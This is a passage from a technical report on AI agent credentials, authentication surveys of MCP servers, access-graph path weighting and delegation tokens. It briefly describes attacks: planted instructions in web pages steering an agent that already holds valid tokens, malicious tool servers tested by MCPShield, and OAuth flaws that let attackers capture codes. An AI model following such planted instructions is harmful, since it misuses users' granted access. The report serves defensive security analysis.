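A credential that is present may not be in use. Claude Code checks several places for its own credentials in a fixed order and uses the first it finds, so an `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` variable takes precedence over the token in its credentials file. Netwrix also reports that Claude Desktop on Windows may read a different copy of its configuration file from the one its "Edit Config" button opens. A scanner that reads the wrong copy will report servers and keys that Claude Desktop never loads.

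Expiry dates are only partial evidence of validity. A token with a month left may no longer work because its owner has revoked it. An expired access token is a reason to lower confidence in the edge, but the refresh token stored beside it may still work.

Some scanners also test whether the keys they find work. Santh Security's secret scanner, for example, has a `--verify` option that checks keys with a live request. The request sends the secret over the network and may leave an entry in the service's log, so a company might reasonably want the option off by default. A failed request doesn't always mean the token is invalid, because some services accept a token only from certain network addresses. A token that works on the developer's machine may fail when the security team tests it from its own office.

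A successful sign-in still doesn't show what the account may do. SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Library* lists two BloodHound extensions that handle this differently. SecretHound converts secret scanners' results into a single kind of edge, `ContainsCredentialsFor`. PrivHound, which looks for ways to gain extra rights on Windows machines, validates the credentials it finds and then checks what their users can access. PrivHound's access check is closer to the derivation rule's last condition, which requires that the credential opens the resource.

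BloodHound's extension for Microsoft agents leaves out relationships it can't confirm. Similarly, for trust between Active Directory domains, SpecterOps tries to keep edges that attackers can't always exploit out of paths, according to its *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2025). An `Authenticates` edge from a revoked key would fail that standard, but the blast-radius search above would still follow it because the search accepts every kind of edge.

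### Why the secrets are there

Okta, which like Netwrix sells identity security products, has studied how agents get their credentials. Its report *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025) examined plugins that connect Microsoft Security Copilot, an assistant for security teams, to other companies' products. Each plugin has a manifest file that describes its tools and how it signs in. Of the third-party manifests on GitHub, 75% supported an API key, 20% a user name and password, and 5% OAuth.

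The study doesn't report how many manifests it examined, and these shares could have come from a sample of only 20, with one plugin using OAuth. They also describe the methods that plugins support, so they are weak evidence of how much access customers gave each key. Microsoft's servers store the credentials for these plugins, so AIHound wouldn't find them on a laptop.

Winterford and colleagues also checked the default configuration files of Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code, and found that every user of the machine could read them. Secrets end up in these files because local servers need them to start. One GitHub server, for example, stops with an error if the file doesn't supply a personal access token. Running the server in a container doesn't hide the token, because the command `docker inspect` can display it.

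Atlassian's official remote server accepts only OAuth, so a scan for static keys would find nothing in the configuration file. The agent might still be able to edit every wiki page and ticket that its user can, because the remote servers that Winterford and colleagues examined gave the agent the same access as the user who authorized it.

The study recommends Okta's Cross App Access and presents a server from Auth0, an Okta company, as a secure alternative, so Okta has a commercial interest in the remedies. That interest is a reason for caution about the plugin percentages, which can't be checked without the list of manifests. It is no reason to doubt the findings about file permissions, because anyone can verify those on their own machine.

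Okta and the research firm Apprize360 Intelligence surveyed 306 chief information security officers and other senior security executives in six countries for *Global CISO Insights 2026*. The data, finalized in June 2026, showed that 21% of organizations govern agents' access with shared credentials or service accounts that have broad permissions. Another 20% leave it to whichever team deployed the agent. Only 46% of respondents were confident that they could centrally control what agents can access.

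These are executives' accounts of their own organizations, and Okta didn't inspect any systems. Executives who can't say what their agents have access to may not know about a token in a developer's home directory either. The sample also leans towards the UK and Japan, which account for 58% of respondents, and includes only about 43 people in the US.

Another survey found much higher use of shared accounts. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that 43% of organizations rely on shared service accounts for agents, 52% use workload identities (accounts for programs) and 31% let agents use people's identities. Respondents could evidently choose several answers, since the shares total more than 100%. The figures probably come from the Cloud Security Alliance's January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Help Net Security's *Who owns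 AI agent access?* (2026) describes that survey and gives the same share of organizations running agents in production as ITPro, 85%. Okta's 21% covers only service accounts with broad permissions, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

According to Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 16% of employees share login credentials and passwords with AI tools. Netwrix found that Cursor keeps conversation logs that every user of the machine can read, so a password pasted into a chat can be exposed even if it isn't in a configuration file.

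## What surveys found about authentication on deployed MCP servers

Okta's figures on shared credentials come from executives' accounts of their own companies. Other researchers have contacted MCP servers directly to see which ones require a credential. One study found OAuth on 30% of servers and another on 8%, while a third found that 83% required authentication of some kind. The studies located their servers in different ways, which explains much of the disagreement.

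### A study of 7,973 remote servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines on the internet, for text that MCP servers typically return, such as `tools/list`. After excluding ordinary web pages, they had 28,715 combinations of network address and port. A script sent each one the `initialize` message that opens an MCP session, and they kept the 7,973 live servers that returned a valid MCP response. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

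| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anyone who can connect to a server without authentication can call its tools. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of these servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a customer-management server that a company had meant for internal use. It gave any caller access to more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The paper doesn't give the size of the selection, so we can't estimate how many of the other open servers expose real data.

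The method may have missed some well-protected servers. A server that requires a token can refuse the opening message with a plain HTTP error, and the paper doesn't explain whether the script counted such refusals as valid responses.

### Flaws in the OAuth servers

After a user approves access through OAuth, the authorization server sends a short-lived code to an address the client has registered, and the client exchanges the code for a token. An extra check called PKCE protects the exchange by requiring a one-time secret that the client created at the start of the process, so only a program with that secret can use the code. MCP clients depend on this check because they often run on users' machines, where they can't keep a long-term secret safe.

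Zhou and colleagues tested only servers with dynamic client registration, which lets a new client register itself without anyone setting it up by hand. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised it. The researchers removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to require no authentication, 573 that they couldn't test and 7 that never asked the user for approval. This left 119 servers, and every one had at least one flaw:

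| Flaw | Servers | Share of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| lets an anonymous client register any return address | 114 | 95.8% |
| lets a client omit or weaken PKCE | 81 | 68.1% |
| doesn't show the user where the code will go | 72 | 60.5% |
| accepts a return address other than the registered one | 28 | 23.5% |
| accepts a client that never registered | 12 | 10.1% |
| uses PKCE with the client but not with the service behind the server | 12 | 10.1% |
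| lets an attacker alter the routing information for a second sign-in | 7 | 5.9% |
| accepts the same code twice | 6 | 5.0% |
| omits the value that protects against forged requests, or makes it predictable | 3 | 2.5% |

These counts add up to 335, although the paper gives a total of 325. The difference is too small to affect the overall picture.

The most common flaw, found in 114 of the 119 servers, doesn't give an attacker access by itself. The attacker also has to get a user to open a link and approve the request, which sends the code to the attacker's address. The user might notice that address if the approval page shows it, but 72 servers don't show it. At least 67 servers must therefore have both problems.

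The 119 servers are about 5% of the OAuth servers in the study, so they don't show that every OAuth server is flawed. The selection probably favours weaker servers, because it leaves out those that require someone to register each client by hand and another 316 that the researchers couldn't test due to strict company access controls. High failure rates also occur outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study, OAuch, in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

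These flaws matter for access graphs because 81 of the 119 servers connect to another service on the user's behalf. An attacker who takes over a user's session with one of these servers can use the tools linked to that user's account. In a graph, this would be an extra edge from the attacker to the server. The user's configuration file would not show that edge, and the agent's own path to the account would stay the same.

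The study shows how many servers request a credential. It didn't test whether they reject tokens meant for a different service, as the MCP specification requires.

### The audit in which 92% lacked OAuth

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) drew on eleven sources, including FOFA, Shodan, certificate records, package registries and directories of MCP servers. Over four runs in July 2026, a program called Petrel confirmed 640 different servers. A second program, Corvus, tested 414 of them for security flaws and found that 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth.

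A server without OAuth may still require an API key or a static token. In the only run for which Padilla counted servers that let anyone call their tools without a credential, 106 of 464 (23%) did. The paper later gives 91.8% as the rate of "unauthenticated servers", which doesn't match that count.

Padilla also reports 687 tool instances that advertise the ability to run system commands without authentication. This count covers all 640 servers, not just the 414 that Corvus tested, and one server can offer several such tools. The paper describes its "critical" servers as those with unauthenticated command execution, and no single run found more than 41 of them. Its conclusion that "hundreds" expose such execution may therefore be true of tools but not of servers. Live checks are also needed to find out whether the advertised tools work.

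The number 687 also appears in *MCP Servers on the Internet*, an April 2026 scan by Censys, a company that maps internet-connected machines. There it is the number of services, out of 12,520, that offer control over a system. Neither source explains the match, which may be a coincidence. The two counts don't confirm each other because they measure different things.

 Censys found only about 90 servers with tools explicitly named `run_command`, `shell_exec` or something similar.

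### Why the OAuth shares differ

Petrel confirmed a server only if the server completed the opening exchange without a credential. Servers that returned an authentication error remained candidates, but Corvus didn't test them. Padilla also writes that all tested servers had no authentication requirement. A server that enforces OAuth from the first message therefore couldn't enter the sample. The 34 servers with OAuth presumably request a token later in the session, or advertise OAuth without enforcing it.

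This selection could account for the whole difference between the two studies. If four out of five OAuth servers in the May study were removed because they refuse the opening message, the 7,973 servers would fall to about 6,030. About 490 of those would use OAuth, which is 8%, the same share as in the audit. Servers that require keys would probably refuse too, and then even more of the OAuth servers would have to drop out for the share to reach 8%. The lower share is therefore not evidence that OAuth became less common between May and July.

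The Censys scan selected for open servers even more directly, because it listed each server's tools without signing in. Censys notes that properly implemented OAuth would have prevented this. The 12,520 services it found show that open servers are numerous, but not what share of all servers they make up. Fifty-two of them identified themselves as DBHub, the database server from this report's first example, but the scan didn't establish whether they were connected to real databases.

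Registries give a very different picture. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 150 servers from Smithery, a commercial registry that also hosts servers, and all 29 remote servers in the official MCP registry. Only 76 were reachable, and 63 of these required authentication:

| Source | Reachable | Required authentication | Open | Connection failed |
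|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smithery | 56 | 53 | 0 | 3 |
| official registry | 20 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

Smithery puts its own OAuth sign-in in front of the servers it hosts, so their developers didn't each have to set it up. The overall figure of 83% depends heavily on the number of Smithery servers in the sample. It would be 72% if the two registries had equal weight. Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, which makes them about a year older than the others.

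| Study | How a server got into the sample | What the sample can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | FOFA or Shodan indexed it, and it gave a valid MCP response | servers that internet search engines can find |
| Padilla | it completed the opening exchange without a credential | public servers that let strangers start a session |
| Censys | it responded to a scan without a credential | open servers on the internet |
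| Sohail | one of two registries listed it, and it was reachable | servers in those registries, mostly on one platform |

The May study is the best guide to public servers overall, but it probably undercounts those on large hosting platforms. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that FOFA and Shodan can miss servers behind content delivery networks, which relay traffic for many sites. Cloudflare runs one of these networks, and 65 of the 76 reachable servers in Sohail's sample were on it. If platforms usually require sign-in to reach such servers, the true share without authentication may be below 40%.

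None of these samples covers servers inside company networks or local servers on laptops. The samples also count every server equally, so an abandoned demonstration counts as much as a server that thousands of agents use. Public servers also come and go quickly, and of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 had disappeared three days later. A security team therefore can't use any of these percentages as the probability that a particular server in its own graph requires a credential.

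### Servers that don't tell callers apart

Asking for a credential doesn't guarantee that a server applies the right person's permissions. Huang and colleagues call the failure to do so caller identity confusion. They looked for it in 6,137 open-source MCP server projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, using a program called MCPAuthChecker that works in three stages:

1. It finds the point in the code where a tool call starts to run.
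2. It traces the possible paths from there to sensitive operations, such as reading a file or running a command, and looks for a permission check tied to the caller.
3. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the program runs the server and calls the tool. A call that succeeds without an authorization error shows that the server's stored authorization was enough.

The researchers ran these live tests on their own machines and didn't contact any deployed servers. They don't report how many projects needed the third stage. In a manual check of 100 projects, the program found 92.3% of the relevant authorization behaviour in Python and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript.

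The headline result is that 2,846 projects, or 46.4%, handle authorization insecurely. The paper's breakdown gives these counts:

| Result | Projects |
|---|---|
| checks authorization correctly on each call | 2,554 |
| never checks authorization | 1,279 |
| checks once, then stores the result and reuses it | 242 |
| checks while running, but relies on shared memory or incomplete checks | 1,639 |

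The three insecure groups add up to 3,160, but there are only 2,846 insecure projects, so some must be in more than one group. Judging from the paper's percentages, only about 5,400 projects received a result. The insecure projects are 53% of those and 46.4% of all 6,137.

A Slack server shows how one caller can use another's authorization. An administrator starts the server with a Slack token that has broad permissions. After Slack accepts the token, the server keeps it for later calls. When a second agent connects, the server uses the same token without checking who is calling. Slack accepts the request because the token is valid, so the second agent can read and post messages without stealing any credentials.

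The risk depends on who can connect to the server. A local server normally takes calls only from the host that started it, so storing one user's authorization may be reasonable. MCPAuthChecker tests local and remote servers through the same proxy, so some projects it flags may be safe in their usual setting. The 46.4% is therefore the share of projects whose code could confuse one caller with another, and the share of deployed servers that strangers can exploit may be quite different. In a separate check of 87 popular projects, Huang and colleagues found 8 with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

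OAuth alone doesn't solve this, because a server can reuse an OAuth token in the same way. Huang and colleagues recommend creating a separate session for each connection, tying the token and the client's identity to that session, and checking every tool call against it.

### What "uses OAuth" can mean in an access graph

*From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2026) examined 87 official servers that pass requests on to companies' web APIs, taken from a catalogue dated July 2025. The servers most often signed in to those APIs with API keys (48.3%), followed by bearer tokens (17.2%) and OAuth (10.3%). The 30% figure for OAuth from May 2026 describes how callers sign in to the servers, so the two figures don't show that OAuth use tripled. Half of the 87 servers also supported only local connections, so the May 2026 study couldn't have found them.

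The protocol doesn't specify how a client's connection to the server relates to the server's connection to the system behind it. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern*, based on a review of about 300 official servers, notes that developers decide how clients authenticate, how the server stores credentials and what privileges it has on the system behind it. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes a common result, in which the deployment contains working credentials for that system but doesn't require callers to authenticate.

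Suppose a scanner finds four payroll servers and labels each one "uses OAuth". The label could be accurate in some sense for all four, yet a clerk's agent could reach different records through each:

| What the server does | What the clerk's agent can reach |
|---|---|
| signs in each caller and gets a payroll token for that person | the records the clerk may open |
| signs in each caller but uses one shared API key for payroll | everything the key opens |
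| signed in to payroll once as an HR manager and reuses that token for everyone | everything the manager may open |
| advertises OAuth but never asks callers for a token, and uses a shared key for payroll | everything the key opens, as can anyone else who can connect |

Zhou and colleagues removed 32 servers for requiring no authentication, although all 32 had advertised an OAuth registration address. Another 50 advertised such an address but returned an error when the researchers tried to use it. A server's protocol version doesn't reliably indicate whether it requires OAuth either. In the Censys scan, 89.4% of the services that let the scanner list their tools without signing in reported the March 2025 version, which supports OAuth.

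An access graph can avoid this ambiguity by recording the two connections separately. For the connection from the agent, it needs to record whether the server actually refuses calls without a valid token. For the connection to the resource, it needs to record whose rights the credential carries and whether the server changes credentials when the caller changes. A tool that turns authentication types into weights needs these facts because the label alone would give all four payroll servers the same weight. A security team can check whether its own servers change credentials between callers by connecting with two test accounts that have different permissions and comparing the records each one gets.

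## Weighting an inferred path by authentication strength

Suppose a scanner has recorded both connections of a payroll server and must assign a weight to the hop from the agent to that server. The server accepts calls from anyone, so no route in the company is easier to use than the one to payroll. A developer who thinks of the weight as "trust" might set it to 0.2 because the server doesn't check who is calling. If the scanner then multiplies the weights along each path, it will rank the route to payroll near the bottom of its report.

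"Trust" in an edge can mean at least three things. An existence score is the probability that the edge is real and a call along it would work. An exposure score is the probability that an attacker could use the edge. An identity score measures how firmly the edge ties a request to a particular caller, which is authentication strength in the strict sense. Removing the login check from a server raises the exposure score of the edge leading to it and lowers the identity score. It may also raise the existence score, since there is no longer a key that can expire. A single number can't represent all these changes, and in the payroll example it represented the wrong one.

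### Four kinds of authentication

| Authentication on the hop | Existence | Exposure | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | high: a call works if the server is running and the caller can connect | high: anyone who can connect can call | none |
| static key | fairly high, unless somebody has revoked the key | medium: anyone with a copy can call until somebody revokes it | weak: the caller has the key, but so may several other people and programs |
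| OAuth token | depends on whether the user has signed in and the agent can renew the token | lower: a thief can use a bearer token only within its scopes and until it expires | fairly strong: the server can tell which client the token belongs to, and usually which user approved it |
| on-behalf-of token | also depends on the user: the same hop may work for Omar and fail for Clara | lower still: a thief gets at most one user's rights | strong: the token identifies the user and the agent separately |

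*AI Identity* describes the exchange that produces an on-behalf-of token. The agent sends the authorization server its own credential and the user's token, and receives a new token that names the user in one field (`sub`) and the agent in another (`act`). If this is a bearer token, the two names don't prove who sent the request. A proof-of-possession token provides that proof by requiring the caller to sign each request, including details such as the address and the time, with a private key. A stolen token is therefore useless without the key.

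The entry for "none" is for a remote server. DBHub, the local database server from the first example, doesn't authenticate its caller either, but the host starts it as a subprocess, so a stranger on the internet can't connect to it. A scanner with one weight for "no authentication" would rate DBHub as exposed as a remote server that doesn't authenticate its callers.

Exposure also depends on the type of attacker. Strong authentication stops a stranger who finds the server on the internet, and a short token lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. Neither does much against someone who plants instructions in a web page, because the agent that follows them already has a valid token. *AI Identity* notes that even for agents with the strongest credentials, authentication establishes who is calling but not whether the next action falls within the agent's task. Strong authentication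 is therefore a good reason to move a path down the list if the path starts with a stranger or a stolen credential. If the path starts with planted text, authentication should hardly change its weight, except that on-behalf-of access limits the attacker to what the current user can open.

A server's inbound and outbound connections also need separate scores. TrueFoundry sells a gateway that sits between agents and tool servers. According to TrueFoundry's *agent identity and governance*, giving an agent its own identity changes only how the gateway identifies and authorizes the caller. The gateway still calls the target as before, with a shared API key if the target uses one. A company that makes this change should raise the identity score of the connection into the gateway and keep the score of the connection out of it the same.

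### Published weights that point in opposite directions

No agent scanner appears to have published weights that turn an authentication type into confidence in an access path. Two scoring systems for MCP come close, but their scores move in opposite directions.

Traceable's *MCP Risk Score* measures exposure by rating each tool from 0 to 10, using a lookup that combines likelihood and impact. Authentication is one factor in the likelihood of an exploit. A tool without authentication usually gets the highest value, one with weak authentication a high value and one with strong authentication a low value. Customers can change all the values. The impact half includes how sensitive the tool's responses are, which agent-bom's blast-radius score leaves out. But Traceable scores each tool separately and doesn't combine tools into paths.

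*The MCP Security Standard*, from a small directory of MCP servers, awards points for good practice. A server gets 20 points for single sign-on, 16 for OAuth, 10 for an API key and 0 for no authentication. These points are closer to a score for how well a server checks identity, and they would not work as path weights. Dividing them by 20 would give OAuth a weight of 0.8 and an API key 0.5, but an open server and every path through it would get 0, so the scanner would delete the paths that anyone can use.

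The same points also undervalue local servers. A server that communicates over stdio gets full marks for transport but nothing for authentication and nothing for token lifetime, because it has no tokens. Even with full marks for everything else, it can't score more than 60 out of 100.

A scanner could avoid these problems by storing the three scores separately. To use invented numbers, an open payroll server might score 0.95 for existence, 0.9 for exposure and 0 for identity, while one that uses on-behalf-of tokens might score 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9. A team looking for dangerous routes would start with the open server, and a team deciding which payroll logs to rely on would prefer the one that uses tokens.

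### Overwatch's confidence scale

Overwatch, the penetration-testing program mentioned earlier, documents its confidence scores in detail, but its developers did not design it to map agents' access. Its graph has nodes for hosts, services, users, credentials and cloud identities but none for AI agents or tool servers. A language model operates Overwatch and chooses which test to run next, but the graph doesn't include that model.

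The scores range from 0 to 1 and describe existence. Overwatch's *Key Concepts* divides them into bands:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.3 | hypothesis | a credential that might work on a service in the same domain |
| 0.3–0.7 | likely | an unverified credential |
| 0.7–0.9 | strong evidence | a successful sign-in |
| 1.0 | confirmed | verified administrator access |

Many of the low scores come from rules that add edges automatically. When a tester finds a new credential, one rule adds a `POTENTIAL_AUTH` edge from it to every compatible service in the same domain. Another links an SSH key to SSH services on related machines, with a confidence of 0.5. A third links every usable credential to any web application with a login form, with a confidence of 0.3. If a test succeeds, Overwatch raises the edge's confidence to 1.0.

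You can't tell from the number alone whether anybody has run that test. *Key Concepts* gives a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for edges that come from rules, but Overwatch lists rules that assign more. One assigns 0.9 to the right to copy a Windows domain's password data, which puts an untested inference in the same band as a successful sign-in. Each edge also has separate fields for the rule that created it, whether anyone has tested it and what happened. An agent scanner would benefit from copying those fields, however it assigns the numbers.

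Overwatch also halves the confidence of a credential's outgoing `POTENTIAL_AUTH` edges when the credential is stale (not recently verified) or expired, with a lower limit of 0.1. For example, an edge at 0.15 drops to 0.1 instead of 0.075. The limit keeps confidence from falling to nearly zero, which suits a tester who may want to try an old password anyway.

Using the same factor for stale and expired credentials is crude. A static key that nobody has tried for a month probably still works, but an expired access token almost certainly doesn't. For agents, halving the edge's weight whenever an hourly token expires would also lower the score of a connection that a refresh token keeps working all day.

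Overwatch has two other sets of numbers that could easily be mistaken for weights by authentication strength. The first gives a plaintext password 1.0, an SSH key 0.8 and a token or certificate 0.7. These weights help set the order in which to test credentials and do not measure how well a credential identifies its owner. The second depends on how much time a credential has left. A credential with less than 30 minutes left is labeled "urgent" but gets a multiplier of 0.3, which lowers its testing priority despite the label.

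Uncertainty about an edge is greatest when its probability is 0.5. *Key Concepts* also recommends testing low-confidence edges because they have the most uncertainty to resolve, but that isn't quite right for a probability. An edge at 0.05 is almost certainly false, and a test will probably just confirm that.

### Combining the hops on one path

Take a path with three hops. The agent may use a reporting server (0.9), the server holds a certain key (0.8) and the key opens the payroll database (0.6). These are again invented existence scores. Multiplying them gives

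0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432

The weakest-link rule takes the lowest score on the path, which gives 0.6.

Multiplying the scores gives the exact probability that the whole path works if each score is the probability that a hop works given that all the earlier ones do. Here, 0.6 would have to be the probability that the key opens payroll, assuming that the server holds it. The hops then needn't be independent. *FASHION* (2019), a paper on securing virtual networks, defines its scores this way for attack graphs, which map the steps of a possible break-in. The score of each exploit is the probability that it works once the attacker has met all its prerequisites.

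Scanners more often score each hop by itself. If three hops score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and we don't know how they depend on each other, we can only say that the path's probability lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The upper limit is the lowest score, because a path can't be more likely than its least likely hop. The lower limit assumes the hops never fail together, so their chances of failure add up to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7, which leaves 0.3.

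The path's probability therefore can't exceed the weakest-link result. It equals that result when the least certain hop guarantees the others. For example, the only evidence for the last hop might be a log entry that shows the agent opening payroll through this server with this key, and the entry may be misattributed. If the entry is correct, the first two hops must also be real, so multiplying by their scores would count the same doubt more than once.

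Multiplication also makes the score depend on how many hops the graph divides a path into. At 0.9 per hop, the DBHub example scores 0.59 as a path of five hops and 0.66 under the derivation rule, which uses four. The weakest-link rule gives 0.9 for both, but it also gives 0.9 to a path of twenty such hops, even though at least one of them is probably not real.

Which rule to use depends on the meaning of the score:

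- Existence scores call for multiplication, with conditional scores if possible.
- Exposure scores also call for multiplication, but only over the hops that the attacker has to force. If planted text already controls the agent, the later hops are part of normal operation and need only exist.
- Identity scores call for the weakest link, because once a hop loses the user's identity, as MongoDB points out, a downstream system can no longer check that user's permissions.

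### Combining several paths

Suppose the reporting server may also hold a second key to payroll. The path through that key shares the 0.9 hop from the agent to the server, and its remaining hops have a combined confidence of 0.5, so by itself it scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. How likely is it that the agent can reach payroll by at least one of the two paths?

If we treat the paths as independent, the agent fails to reach payroll only if both fail separately:

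1 − (1 − 0.432) × (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.688

But both paths depend on the agent being able to use the server. If it can't, they fail together. The correct calculation, assuming that the other hops are independent, counts the shared hop once. Past that hop, the first path has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the second 0.5:

0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.48) × (1 − 0.5)] = 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.666

The difference is small here because the shared hop is very likely to be real, but it can be much larger when that hop is doubtful. Suppose the scanner assigns a probability of only 0.3 to the agent loading the server at all, and ten paths lead on from there, each with a probability of 0.8. Each complete path then has a probability of 0.24, and treating the ten as independent gives a combined probability of 0.94. The true figure can't be higher than 0.3, since every path depends on the agent loading the server. Agent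 graphs often have this shape because one server can offer dozens of tools.

Attack graph researchers have long known about this problem. *FASHION* combines alternative routes with the independent formula but warns that attack paths often overlap, so the independence assumption may fail. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) explains that multiplying the probabilities of a node's parents is exact if the graph has no loops and approximate otherwise. Two routes that split and later rejoin count as a loop here. Exact methods work through the shared events first, much as the calculation above did. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) criticises simpler measures, such as the number of paths or the length of the shortest one, because most of them ignore how paths and flaws depend on each other.

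When many routes overlap, exact calculation can become slow, so a scanner can estimate the answer by simulation. In each round, it randomly decides whether each edge exists, using the edge's score as the probability, then runs a breadth-first search to check whether the agent can reach payroll. After 10,000 rounds, the share in which the agent reaches payroll is a good estimate. The simulation handles shared edges correctly because each edge has only one state per round. The formula for independent paths is good enough when the paths share no edges, or only edges that are almost certain.

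Neither method accounts for separate edges that rest on the same guess. A scanner might infer from the variable name `PAYROLL_KEY` that two different servers can open the payroll database. The graph would show two unrelated edges, but both would be wrong if the key actually belongs to a test system. To handle this, the simulation would have to treat the guess as a separate event that both edges depend on.

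### Data for calibrating the weights

The calculations above are only as reliable as their input scores. Existence scores are calibrated if about 80% of the edges scored 0.8 turn out to be real, about 60% of those scored 0.6, and so on. Overwatch's documentation gives no test results to support its values, including the halving. The survey shares can't replace such results, because each survey found its servers in a different way.

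A company could collect the data itself by drawing a random sample of edges from its graph, making a harmless call along each with a test account, and recording the result with the authentication type and the source and age of the evidence. The sample needs to be random because testers tend to try the most promising edges first, which would make the scanner look more accurate than it is.

To estimate a share near 80% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the company needs to test about 62 edges for each combination of authentication types. Four types on the agent's side of a server and four on the resource's side make 16 combinations, which require roughly 1,000 tests. Few companies have that many servers, so developers of scanners would probably have to pool results from several customers.

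The company should test some complete paths as well as single edges, and compare the share of paths that work with the predicted share, because errors in the edges may occur together. Five well-calibrated edges can still produce a badly calibrated path if they all rely on the same outdated file.

Exposure scores need a separate set of attempted attacks for each kind of attacker, because a stranger, a thief and the author of a planted instruction use different hops. Identity scores mostly need yes-or-no facts, and the earlier test with two accounts can supply some of them.

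*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores another kind of trust, whether a server behaves as described. Before an agent uses a server, MCPShield makes mock calls with invented arguments, and a language model judges each result. The deny score is the share of calls that the model rejects, so 3 rejections in 20 calls would give 0.15. If the score exceeds a threshold, MCPShield refuses the server. The complete system also isolates tools and reviews their past behaviour. In tests with 76 malicious servers and six models, it raised the average rate of successful defence from 10% to 95%.

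This score is based on observing the server's responses, which most access scanners can't do. It can't replace the other scores, though, because a non-malicious payroll server with a shared administrator key could pass every mock call and still let a clerk's agent see everyone's salary.

Until a team has suitable data, it could sort paths by their weakest kind of evidence: tested, read from a configuration, or guessed. This applies the weakest-link rule with categories instead of numbers. agent-bom already ranks paths by evidence quality first, and BloodHound's extension for Microsoft agents leaves out edges it can't confirm. Describing a path as "guessed from a variable name" also gives the reader something to check, unlike a score such as 0.432.

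### The delegation behind the last hop

Suppose Clara asks a planning agent for last month's invoice total. The planner delegates the job to a reporting agent, which calls the reporting server with a short-lived OAuth token valid only for that server. This last hop is about as well authenticated as a bearer token allows, but an ordinary token doesn't establish whether Clara asked for anything or what job the planner was allowed to delegate.

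*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a study of legal infrastructure for AI, notes that MCP doesn't readily address delegation from a person to an agent and then to another agent. According to Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026), each new hop adds a hidden assumption that a call deserves trust because the call before it did. A high score on the last hop therefore can't make up for a missing check between the planner and the reporting agent, so the weakest-link rule gives the whole chain the identity score of the unchecked hop.

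Papers disagree about how much of a delegation chain OAuth can already record. *AIP*, which proposes an Agent Identity Protocol, states that exchanging one OAuth token for another leaves no record of the original chain. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that the token exchange standard lets a token contain nested `act` fields, which list the successive agents, and a `may_act` field, which restricts who may act for whom. *Bounded Agents* seems to be right about the standard, although these fields only help a server if somebody fills them in and the server checks them. *Bounded Agents* considers it a more important gap that the exchange doesn't automatically reduce permissions at each hop, even when the chain is recorded.

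*AIP*'s remedy is a token that grows as the job moves from agent to agent. For Clara's request, it would work like this:

1. Clara's system creates the first block and signs it. The block allows `find_invoice` and `run_query`, and sets a spending limit, a maximum number of delegations and an expiry time.
2. The planner adds a block that names the reporting agent, limits it to `find_invoice` and gives the purpose of the job. It signs the block with its own key.
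3. The reporting agent sends the whole token along with its tool call.
4. The server checks every signature and every limit. A call to `find_invoice` goes through, and a call to `run_query` fails.

An agent can add a block that narrows the token's permissions, but the token fails verification if a block would widen them. An access graph would represent this restriction as a condition on the path, not a weight. If the server enforces the token, the reporting agent can't reach `run_query` on this job at all, so multiplying that hop by 0.2 would be wrong.

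The technical overhead is small. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and a token with five delegations takes less than a millisecond to verify. In a test with two agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to a job of about 2.7 seconds, or 0.086%. These measurements come from a single computer, with tool calls going over its local network connection, and the two-agent test had only ten runs.

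*AIP* also reports that the protocol rejected all 600 attempted attacks (six attacks repeated 100 times each), while ordinary signed tokens stopped 67%. The two attacks that ordinary tokens missed were exceeding the maximum number of delegations and leaving the purpose blank. Both break rules that the protocol introduces, so a token format without those rules could hardly have caught them. A comparison with a real OAuth 2.1 system, which the paper leaves to future work, would be more informative, particularly if it included nested `act` fields.

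Adoption would probably be a much bigger burden than the extra milliseconds. Agents need their own signing keys, and every tool server needs code to verify the tokens. A server that skips the checks provides no protection. Another obstacle, according to *AI Identity*, is that services have no shared vocabulary for permissions. If one service has a permission called `read_invoices` and another has one called `finance.view`, a program can't tell whether one is narrower than the other. The survey also found no production-ready standard for tracing a chain of several agents back to a person.

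The protocol's first version has no working system for revoking tokens and relies on lifetimes of less than an hour, so someone who captures a token may be able to replay it until it expires. The chain can also end too early. If the reporting server verifies Clara's token and then logs in to the database as `reports`, the database still receives only the shared login.

Even a perfectly enforced chain can't stop an agent from misusing permissions it was correctly granted. *Bounded Agents* observes that a token may allow an agent to read documents and send email without containing any rule against emailing those documents to an outsider.

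## From access to data leaks: toxic flow analysis and MCP-SEC

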